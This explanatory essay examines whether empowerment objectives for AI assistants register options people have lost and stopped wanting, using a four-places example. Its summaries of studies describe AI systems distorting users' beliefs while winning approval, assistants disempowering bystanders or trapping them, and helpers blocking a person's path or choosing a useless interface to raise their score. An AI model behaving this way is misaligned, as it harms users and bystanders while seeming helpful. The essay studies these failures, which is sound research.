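# Whether human empowerment objectives detect lost options that people no longer want

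## Adapted preferences and assistance that does not ask what people want

Human empowerment objectives reward an AI assistant during training for increasing what a person is able to do. The assistant might be a robot that clears heavy boxes out of a hallway, or a coding tool that fills in the predictable lines of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. Researchers have proposed measuring what a person is able to do by how much their actions influence what happens later, how much the situations they end up in vary, or how many goals they could reach if they tried. None of these measures requires the assistant to work out what this particular person wants.

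People often stop wanting what they cannot have. Someone whose options have shrunk may sincerely report being content, and an assistant that relies on such reports will not detect the loss. An empowerment objective would do better if its value fell when a person lost an option they no longer wanted. Options also narrow in a second way, when a person stops thinking about an option that is still open. This reduces the outcomes the person considers rather than the outcomes they can bring about, and an objective could detect one kind of narrowing and miss the other.

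### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes declares them sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), used the story to argue against the utilitarian idea that satisfying people's wants should decide what is just. By that test, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since it thinks they are sour. But it thinks so because it expects never to get any, so its indifference can hardly justify keeping it from them.

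Elster's name for the phenomenon is adaptive preference formation. An adapted preference is a preference that has shifted toward what is available because other options were closed or out of reach. The "because" carries most of the weight. A person who tries opera, dislikes it and stops buying tickets has changed their preferences without adapting them, as the tickets are still on sale. Nothing in a present want displays its causal history, which is why adaptation is hard to spot and also why Elster has to separate it from deliberate character planning, where people set out to reshape their own wants. (The fable is a slightly loose fit. The fox acquires a false belief about the grapes, whereas a fox that simply lost its taste for grapes would have an adapted preference and no mistaken belief at all.)

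In the 1985 lectures *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen describes a human counterpart. This person is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made them satisfied with their life.

### Why asking and watching can both fail

A satisfaction report can miss a loss in two ways. In the milder case, the person has learnt to be happy without something they still value, which Sen points out is not puzzling. A survey of contentment would miss that loss, but asking "would you like it back?" would reveal it. In the worse case, the person no longer wants what they lost. On Sen's account, people whom society treats badly adjust their desires to what is feasible because they have lost hope and fear disappointment, so asking them directly would not reveal the loss either.

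Better interviewing may not reveal lost options that people no longer want. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (Colburn, 2011) treats adaptation as an unconscious process whose explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. If that is right, someone with an adapted preference can answer every question honestly and thoughtfully and still not mention the option they lost.

Economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they do. Under the theory of revealed preference, an observer infers that someone who takes *x* when *y* is available prefers *x* to *y*. It is easy to forget that *y* must be available. If a fox eats berries under a vine it cannot reach, its choice reveals nothing about how much it wants grapes. An observer who knows how high the vine is will suspend judgement, but one who does not know will conclude that the fox prefers berries. That conclusion may even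 be true by then, because the fox may have stopped wanting grapes. Choice is connected to valuing partly through desire, as Sen notes, so anything that changes what the fox desires also changes what it chooses, and it may ignore the grapes even if somebody later lowers the vine.

### Assistants that learn what people want

Much of the work on aligning AI systems with people relies on this kind of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace two of its main methods back to revealed preference. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person act and looks for a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that would explain the behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a system's outputs, and the developers train the system toward whatever a model of those ratings scores highly. Neither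 method requires perfectly rational people. The usual assumption is that a person picks option *c* with a probability that rises with its expected utility *U*(*c*):

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose an assistant applies this formula and wrongly believes that a closed option is open. Each day the person does not pick the option, the assistant lowers its estimate of the option's utility, and so has little reason to reopen it. If the assistant knows the option is closed, the formula gives it no evidence about the option's utility either way. It then has to rely on its prior assumptions or ask the person, whose answer may reflect preferences that have adapted to the loss.

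Another problem arises when the assistant itself removed the option. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences change, possibly under the influence of the system that serves them. Its survey of earlier economics classes Elster's adaptive preferences as unintended changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that training a system to satisfy expressed preferences does not distinguish between respecting people's agency and getting compliance by shaping what they come to want. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) criticizes revealed preference as a measure of welfare for the same reason, since a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to narrow.

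Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They used an automated classifier to flag interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Flagged interactions of all three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The results differed by kind when the transcript held signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who had taken on a false belief, the group least likely to have noticed anything wrong, still approved more than average. Users who had made judgments or taken actions out of line with their own values approved much less, and their transcripts often contained expressions of regret.

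This is indirect evidence about lost options. The users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, judgments and actions, and explicitly not by the person's capacities. They found that users can still approve of a conversation when they have not noticed that it harmed them.

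### Assistants that leave goals out

A goal-agnostic objective does not depend on an estimate of what a person wants. The original argument for it was that people's goals are hard to estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people act against their stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change them. An assistant that optimises a wrong guess can do harm.

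*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches directly. A simulated person stood at the centre of a grid, boxed in by four blocks too heavy to move, and headed for a goal square as greedily as the blocks allowed. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. One version kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every step the person took. Over 100 trials with random goals, it always succeeded when it had two candidates and one was the true goal. Success fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. A second version ignored goals and favoured positions from which the person and the blocks could end up in many distinct arrangements. It succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal inference with two candidates including the true goal.

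Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the person's true goal. The person could not get any closer, so they stood next to it and waited. This gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there. This is close to the fox's situation, except that the simulated person never stopped wanting the square. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an assistant guesses wrong about a fixed goal, but not what happens when a person gives up the goal.

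In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) designed an objective for an assistant that neither knows people's actual goals nor forms beliefs about them, and works from the wide range of goals a person might have. They hypothesized that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both useful and safe. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a coding assistant on programs that people had already written, without ratings or other user feedback. They avoided feedback partly because human values may change over time.

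Assistance that does not ask what people want might avoid the problem of adapted preferences altogether. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes empowerment, the field's original measure, as independent of any task, goal or external reward. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise describes goals as completely absent from it. If preferences never enter the calculation, it should make no difference whether they have adapted.

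Whether an empowerment objective detects lost options that people no longer want depends on what information about their behaviour it uses. Heitzig and Potham's objective requires a model of how people would behave given each possible goal. The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses people's actual behaviour. Because behaviour depends partly on what people want, an objective with no term for preferences can still change in value when preferences change.

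### States, actions and bits

The proposed measures use the same few terms. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the person is and which roads are open. An *action* is something the person or the assistant can do in that state. The current state and everyone's actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person's policy describes how they actually behave, whatever the reason, such as a settled preference, a habit or ignorance of the alternatives.

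*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For an outcome *S* that takes each value *s* with probability *p*(*s*),

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s).$$

Entropy is measured in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each ruling out half the remaining outcomes, are enough to find the right one. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

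*Mutual information* is the amount of uncertainty about one thing that disappears on learning another. Between an action *A* and a later state *S*, it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known.

Entropy includes variety from any source, while mutual information includes only the part that varies with the person's actions. Suppose a box has a red button, a green button and a lamp that can light up in either colour, and a person presses each button half the time. If the lamp always matches the button, its colour has 1 bit of entropy and knowing which button was pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp picks its colour at random, the entropy is still 1 bit but the mutual information is zero, because the buttons have no effect. A lamp that matches nine times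 in ten gives about 0.53 bits of mutual information.

If the lamp works perfectly but the person presses only the red button, the lamp is always red. There is no uncertainty about its color to remove, so the mutual information is again zero, even though the green button still works. Both quantities depend on how often the person takes each action as well as on what the actions can do.

### One person, four places

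A person sets out from home each day and can reach four places: the library, the market, the coast and the city. There is one action for each place, and it always leads there. At first the person visits each place a quarter of the time. Some months later the person visits only the library and the market, half the time each, and says, if asked, that life is fine.

At least four different histories fit these facts.

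1. The routes to the coast and the city closed. A landslide took the coast road, say, and the bus company dropped the city line. The person minded for a while and then stopped wanting to go. This is an adapted preference.
2. Both routes are open, but the person no longer thinks of them. Perhaps an assistant that suggests outings has proposed nothing but the library and the market for a year. The coast and the city have dropped out of the person's consideration set, the available options that a person actually attends to when choosing.
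3. Both routes are open, and the person thinks about the coast and the city, weighs them up and declines.
4. The person closed the routes on purpose. Both places have casinos, the person was losing money in them, and so they gave up their travel pass under an arrangement that they cannot reverse on a bad day.

In every case, the person later goes to the library half the time and the market half the time. The person can reach only those two places in cases 1 and 4, but can reach all four in cases 2 and 3. Cases 1 and 4 differ in who closed the routes and whether the person endorses the closure. Cases 2 and 3 differ only in whether the person thought of the coast and the city.

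The right response from an assistant varies too. In case 1, reopening the coast road seems to help the person even though they never asked for it. In case 2, the person might welcome a reminder that the coast exists. In case 3, there is nothing to repair. In case 4, an assistant that handed back the travel pass would undo a decision the person made for good reasons.

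## Empowerment as the most a person's actions could change

The person who presses only the red button could still turn the lamp green. Empowerment includes this unused ability because it is defined as the largest mutual information between button and lamp that any mixture of presses could produce. For this lamp, an even mixture of red and green presses gives the maximum, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit even if they never press the green button.

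### The definition

Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure. For someone who is now in state *s*, the definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) gave in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* comes to

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of *n* actions starting now, at time *t*. In the simplest version, the person fixes the whole sequence in advance. $S_{t+n}$ is the state *n* steps later. In the original definition, it includes only what the agent's own sensors register at that moment, so effects the agent never perceives, such as the firing of one particular neuron, do not count. The number of steps *n* is the horizon, which the user of the measure must choose. $p(a^n)$ gives a probability to each possible sequence, and the formula takes the largest mutual information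 over all such distributions.

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. A channel connects a sender's signals to what a receiver gets, with some chance of error, and its capacity is the most information it could carry if the sender used the signals in the best possible proportions. Unlike mutual information, capacity does not depend on how often the sender actually uses each signal, so a telegraph line has the same capacity whether or not its operator is sending anything. Klyubin and colleagues treated actions as the signals and the later sensor reading as what the receiver gets. Capacity then depends only on the probability of each later state given each sequence of actions.

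Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the action distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state, not a model of what the human will do. Even an agent that maximises its own empowerment does not choose its actions from this distribution. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) give the example of an agent that may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because jumping is one more thing it could do, but never jumps.

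A person's preferences don't affect their empowerment. Preferences influence which actions the person chooses, but the formula replaces those choices with the mixture of actions that would give them the most influence over what happens. The rest of the formula describes what would happen if they acted, which depends on the roads and the buses. The 2013 introduction *Empowerment* opens by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, but a corkscrew adds just as much to the empowerment of someone who has given up wine.

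### Computing the maximum

When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the later state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of that state. It reaches its maximum when all the reachable states are equally likely.

If outcomes are partly random, the best mixture is no longer obvious, because a reliable action tells an observer more than an unreliable one. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It begins by giving every action the same probability and works out how likely each later state would be. It then gives each action a score for how far its outcomes stand out from that overall mix:

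$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

The average of these scores is the mutual information for the current mixture. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the results to add up to one, and repeats with the new mixture. It stops when the average hardly changes.

Suppose a person can always walk to the library, or can take a bus to the coast. Half the time the bus breaks down outside the library, and they spend the day there instead. If they chose each action with equal probability, they would end up at the library 75% of the time and at the coast 25%. The library action would score 0.415 bits and the coast action 0.208, for an average of 0.311. Reweighting changes the probabilities of choosing each action to about 54% for the library and 46% for the coast, which raises the average to 0.317. The probabilities settle at 60%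 and 40%, which need not match how often the person actually makes each trip. Both actions then score 0.322 bits, so further reweighting changes nothing. The person's empowerment is therefore 0.322 bits, compared with 1 bit if the bus never broke down.

*Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) restates the standard guarantee that the repeated calculation converges to the capacity as the number of rounds grows. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the problem is concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak, and that each state's problem can be solved without information from neighbouring states. The calculation is difficult because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has 25 possible sequences over two steps and nearly ten million over ten.

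### Scoring the four cases

In the example of the library, the market, the coast and the city, each action always takes the person to one particular place. If each step is one day and we record only where the person spends it, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places they can reach.

| Situation | Places within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 bits |
| Case 1: routes closed, and the person stopped wanting to go | 2 | 1 bit |
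| Case 2: routes open, but the person no longer thinks of them | 4 | 2 bits |
| Case 3: routes open, and the person considers them and declines | 4 | 2 bits |
| Case 4: the person closed the routes on purpose | 2 | 1 bit |

Closing the two routes reduces the person's empowerment by 1 bit, however content they are. The reduction is the same on the day of the landslide, when they still mind, and a year later, when they have lost interest. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to clear the coast road at either time. Satisfaction reports and observed choices could not provide that reason once the person's preferences had adapted.

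(The figure of 1 bit assumes that a closed route removes the action altogether. If the person could still set out for the coast, and turning back meant a day at home, then home would be a third outcome and the score would be about 1.58 bits. It would still be lower than before.)

Klyubin and colleagues showed the same effect in simulation in their other paper of that year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. An agent on an endless grid could stay put or step to one of the four neighbouring squares. In five steps it could reach any of 61 squares, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could not move. The agent's empowerment fell as it got closer to the box, down to 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable squares. The calculation did not include any information about whether boxes are bad or whether the agent wanted to reach any of the missing squares.

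The measure also cannot distinguish the cases in two pairs from the table. Cases 2 and 3 both score 2 bits. If an assistant has suggested only the library and the market for a year, until the person forgot about everywhere else, it has not lowered their empowerment, and it gains nothing by mentioning the coast. Cases 1 and 4 both score 1 bit, so an assistant maximizing empowerment would, if it could, reopen the road closed by the landslide and also return the travel pass to someone who gave it up to stay out of casinos.

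### From a robot's own drive to a person's options

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment as a general drive to guide an animal or robot that had no particular task, not as a way to help people. They thought it might also help explain how evolution shapes behaviour when feedback through death is so sparse. They summarised the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open," and pointed to the board game Othello, where players made a breakthrough once they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

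Salge and Polani extended the measure from the robot to the person beside it. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics that did not require a robot to understand words like "harm". They proposed that a robot should maintain three quantities. The first was its own empowerment, so that it would avoid getting stuck or destroyed. The second was the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses, which would keep it close enough to be useful and responsive to gestures. The third was human empowerment, the capacity from the person's actions to the person's own later perceptions. This uses the same formula as before, but the robot now acts to change the person's score.

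In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocked a person's way. The robot could safely block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood close enough to obstruct them, and when the robot was far away, its position made no difference. A robot acting to increase this score would therefore step into the beam and stay out of the person's way without any instruction about lasers. These were proof-of-principle simulations, and Salge and Polani did not present the idea as a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots.

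### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues turned the proposal into a training method and tried it with people. They trained an assistant by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions. The second term is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much it weighs.

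The grid of heavy blocks was small enough for the assistant to estimate empowerment directly, by simulating 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements. When the person was boxed in at the centre, the empowerment assistant always succeeded, while goal inference with a large or wrong set of candidate goals failed about half the time. But the empowerment assistant took more than twice as many steps as one that knew the goal, which needed 1.91 on average. The gap in success was much smaller when two blocks trapped the person in a corner, where goal inference with a large or wrong set of candidates succeeded 90 to 92% of the time and empowerment 100%. The step counts leave out failed trials, so they don't measure how long people stayed stuck.

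Estimating empowerment directly was too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person is using it. Du and colleagues therefore simulated a handful of random action sequences from the current state and used the variance of the final states as a proxy. If random actions lead to widely different states, the person presumably has a lot of control. In the grid, the assistant using this proxy succeeded in 100% of trials from the centre and 99% from the corner, but took longer than with the direct estimate (6.71 and 8.79 steps).

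The test with people used Lunar Lander, a simple video game that most people find very hard, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot received the player's recent commands and could override them, but it was not given the flags' location. Du and colleagues compared copilots trained with and without the empowerment bonus. In this test, the bonus was the variance in the lander's final position over ten random simulations.

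The first tests used deliberately flawed software pilots. A pilot that pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot trained on the bonus. The bonus also helped a pilot that did nothing and one that only steered sideways. It made no real difference to a pilot that kept repeating its last action (37.3% with the bonus and 38.4% without).

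Twenty people then played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each copilot in a counterbalanced order. On average they landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (standard deviations of 7 and 9 points), a significant difference (p < 0.0001). Players also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher on average for leaving them enough control, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some commented that it steadied the craft but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters.

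The study is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it increased what they were able to do. The player and the copilot flew the same craft, so the variance measured what the lander could do, not what the player could do alone. Both copilots also got a reward for landing at the right place, so their training involved goals even though they could not see them. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to hover and prevent landing. Every player wanted to land between the flags throughout, so here too nobody gave up a goal.

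Later work has mostly moved away from channel capacity. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Tim Franzmeyer and others (2022) rewarded an assistant for preserving another agent's choice, again measured by the variety of states that agent could reach. Subsequent systems, including Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, use effective empowerment, the mutual information under a particular policy, because it is easier to compute. Heitzig and Potham replaced capacity because it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals and doesn't account for people's limited rationality. For example, capacity counts the coast as reachable even if the only way there involves four connections that no real passenger would work out.

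### Closed routes that the score can miss

The score of 1 bit in case 1 depends on the assistant looking far enough ahead and having the right list of actions. If either condition fails, the score may stay the same even when an option is actually closed off.

The simplest problem is the horizon. If the coast is three hours away and the assistant uses a horizon of two hours, the coast was never part of the score, so a landslide that cuts it off does not change the score. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a maze of 100 squares at several horizons. From the best-placed square, the agent could reach 5 squares in one step, about 46 in five and about 85 in ten. A new wall beyond the horizon would not affect the score. Salge and Polani call the horizon a critical limitation and point out that a short one can also overstate a loss. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now to limit damage later,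 and a short horizon includes only the restriction.

With a short horizon, a person's preferences can also affect the robot's behavior indirectly, by influencing where the person goes. In the laser simulation, the robot gains by blocking the beam only while the person is close enough to walk past it within the horizon. Someone who no longer wants whatever lies beyond the beam has no reason to go near it, so the robot gains nothing by blocking it. The score for any given position still doesn't depend on what the person wants.

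A wrong list of actions has similar effects. Salge and Polani note that to compute a person's empowerment, a robot has to identify the person, what they can do and what they can perceive. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the two useful ones. A robot that misjudged the person's size would calculate a different value. In the four-places example, an assistant that treats the coast road as open after it closes will still report 2 bits, and one that never had the coast on its list will not record a loss when the road closes.

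It matters how the assistant gets its list of the person's possible actions. In the grid, it correctly assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring square. Du and colleagues say that in a shared workspace the assistant gets the list by observation. If it observes someone who stopped visiting the coast years ago, it may well conclude that this person can't visit the coast. The maximum in the formula would then be taken over a set of actions that leaves out what the person has stopped doing.

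Uncertainty about what an action will do lowers empowerment, and Salge and Polani point out that the effect is the same whether the world is unpredictable or the robot's model is poor. The half-reliable bus gave the person 0.322 bits, where a reliable one would have given 1. An assistant with too little data to tell whether the bus runs would compute the same 0.322 bits for a perfectly reliable service, and would then record a smaller loss when the service ended.

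The variance proxy can go wrong even with a correct model. Suppose the four places are stations along a railway line at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the library and the market at the two ends. If a random trip is equally likely to end at any station, the variance of the final position is 1.25. If trains then stop serving the two middle stations, empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, but the variance rises to 2.25 because the remaining places are further apart on average. An assistant trained on the proxy would get a reward for the closure. Variance also includes scatter that the person does not control, such as the lamp's random colour. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is similar in every state and small relative to the effects of actions. They attribute its rare failure in the grid to inaccuracy, which could lead the assistant to block the goal.

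Even an exact calculation of empowerment can miss lost options, because empowerment is a single total and a gain elsewhere can offset the loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, three time steps and an assistant choosing between two interfaces. One lets the person reach every goal. The other makes all four unreachable but gives the person seven unrelated switches. Measured over everything that happens in the three steps, the first interface allows 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.7 bits of empowerment. With the second, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 512 histories, or 9 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the second interface.

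### One person's empowerment at another's expense

All these scores concern one person. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner studied the effects on bystanders using Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds they built. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant whose only objective is to raise the user's empowerment. The researchers found that this assistant can substantially reduce the bystander's influence and rewards.

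A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), measures how often this happens. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes in the way. The bystander counted as disempowered if their total empowerment over an episode was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. An assistant that could only push boxes disempowered the bystander in 43% of layouts, and one that could also pull them did so in 56%. The rate was 31% for an assistant that could move any box from anywhere, and 27% for one that could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

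In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because freeing the bystander did not help the user.

These results do not favour goal inference. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49 to 61% of layouts when they had any of the first three sets of abilities, and in 96% when they could freeze the bystander. The difference between the two objectives was significant only for the two more capable assistants.

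Yang and colleagues define their measure as effective empowerment over three steps, not channel capacity in the strict sense. Effective empowerment depends on how people actually behave, but the estimation procedure tries each possible first action equally often and then has everyone move at random. The estimates therefore don't depend on what the user and the bystander want. Capacity doesn't either, but calculating it involves searching for the best mixture of actions, which this procedure does not do. The comparison with a random assistant also needs some care, since an assistant that moves boxes at random may happen to free a bystander who would stay trapped if there were no assistant.

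An empowerment objective detects a lost option only if the loss affects the person whose empowerment the assistant computes. If the assistant gets its user to the coast by taking the last seat on the bus every day, the user's score is as high as it can be, and the calculation leaves out the neighbour who can no longer go. The neighbour may eventually stop wanting to go, and would then not complain about the loss either.

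One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The user reached their own goals significantly less often. Yang and colleagues do not claim that equal weights are right. An assistant with many bystanders would also have to know what each of them can do.

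## Measures computed from what the person actually does

Finding a channel capacity requires searching over everything the person could do, including things they have never done. An assistant that learns by watching has no recordings of those untried actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that estimating another agent's empowerment requires a list of its possible actions and a simulator in which to try them. Even with both, the search is often infeasible in large environments. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, say they know of no method that maximises empowerment at scale in complex, continuous environments.

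Methods that do scale mostly use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual policy instead of the maximum over all policies. An assistant can estimate it from recordings of ordinary behaviour. Effective empowerment can never exceed the channel capacity, because the capacity is a maximum over mixtures that include the person's policy.

The change affects which interface an assistant chooses, which is a better argument for it than convenience. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, someone who cares only about their four goals has no reason to touch the seven unrelated switches on one interface, so their effective empowerment with it is zero. With the other interface it is 2 bits, because each of the four equally likely goals leads to a different result. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore chooses the interface that works, whereas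 an assistant that maximises capacity does not.

The assistant chooses correctly because it gets no credit for preserving options the person never uses. But once someone has stopped going to the coast, it gets no credit for keeping that trip possible either. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this dependence on behaviour as an advantage, since the aim is to help people reach the states they desire, not all states. The same dependence lets preferences influence the objective even though it never estimates them.

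### Estimating effective empowerment from recordings

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It scores each moment by the mutual information between the person's present action $a^H$ and a state $s^+$ some random number of steps later:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

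The fraction compares how likely the later state was given the person's action with how likely it was without knowing the action. A discount factor γ sets how far ahead the later state tends to be (with γ = 0.9, ten steps on average). The assistant maximises a discounted sum of these scores over time, so it may accept less influence for the person now in return for more later.

Estimating either probability directly is difficult when a state is, say, an image of a kitchen. ESR estimates their ratio instead:

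1. The person and the assistant act together. The system stores each state, both of their actions, and a state that came later.
2. Three neural networks turn these records into lists of numbers. The first, φ, takes the state and both actions. The second, φ′, takes the state and the assistant's action but leaves out the person's. The third, ψ, takes the later state.
3. Training pushes the output of φ to line up with the output of ψ for the later state that really followed, and not with later states from other records. It does the same for φ′. This is called contrastive learning.
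4. After training, the match between φ and ψ gives the logarithm of how much likelier the later state was in that situation than in general, up to a constant. The match between φ′ and ψ gives the same quantity without knowledge of the person's action. Subtracting one from the other leaves the logarithm in the formula above, again up to a constant.

The assistant's reward is this difference:

$$r = \big(\varphi(s, a^R, a^H) - \varphi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+),$$

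where $a^R$ is the assistant's own action. The assistant learns from that reward, the pair produce new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

In the example of the four places, suppose someone visits each place equally often. They are four times as likely to end up at the library once we know they set out for it, so each trip contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If they split their trips evenly between the library and the market, the ratio is 2 and each trip contributes 1 bit. If they never go to the coast, it adds nothing to the average, whether or not the road there is open.

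The researchers first tested ESR on the grid of movable blocks, with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, Du and colleagues' earlier method did about as well and learned faster. With more blocks ESR earned clearly higher rewards, while the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In a layout called Cramped Room, the average reward was 91 with ESR, 69 with the random assistant, 39 with an assistant that inferred the person's reward function, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In two other layouts, ESR beat the random assistant by 21% and 40%. (The random assistant is the more useful comparison, since neither of the other two did noticeably better than it in any layout.)

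A program that had learned by imitation played the human cook, so no people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may behave differently. The results show that effective empowerment can help a partner with a task the partner is still pursuing, but they don't show what the assistant does once the partner has given up a task.

### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone, so they defined three simpler measures of how much choice another agent (the "leader") has. All three use the leader's actual policy.

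Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader might be in *n* steps from now, counting every state with a probability above zero. Entropic choice also takes the probabilities into account:

$$EC_n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t).$$

The entropy of the leader's future state is at most the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it when all the possible states are equally likely. Immediate choice measures this entropy only one step ahead and assumes that every action leads to a different state. The entropy of the next state then equals the entropy of the leader's next action, so the helper does not need to predict states.

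Entropic choice equals effective empowerment when every action has one certain outcome. Otherwise it is larger, because it includes variety that the leader does not control, such as the colour of the random lamp. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate the leader's entropic choice given the helper's actions, so that the helper is not rewarded for its own unpredictable movements.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used leaders that were software agents whose policies, already learned, stayed fixed while the helper trained. In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In a game where two agents had to approach an apple from different sides, a helper rewarded for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers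 rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the choice reward gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas being caught was rare.

In one experiment, the apple, the only thing the leader wanted, was at the end of a dead-end corridor that the leader could enter without help. With a short horizon and a high weight on future rewards, the helper blocked the entrance. The leader would have had few places to go from inside the dead end, so the helper scored better by keeping the leader out. A longer horizon fixed the problem.

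### The four cases get the same score

In the four-place example, each action has only one possible destination, so effective empowerment and entropic choice are equal. The person goes to four places equally often at first and ends up going to two.

| Situation | Empowerment (the maximum) | Effective empowerment and entropic choice | Discrete choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 places |
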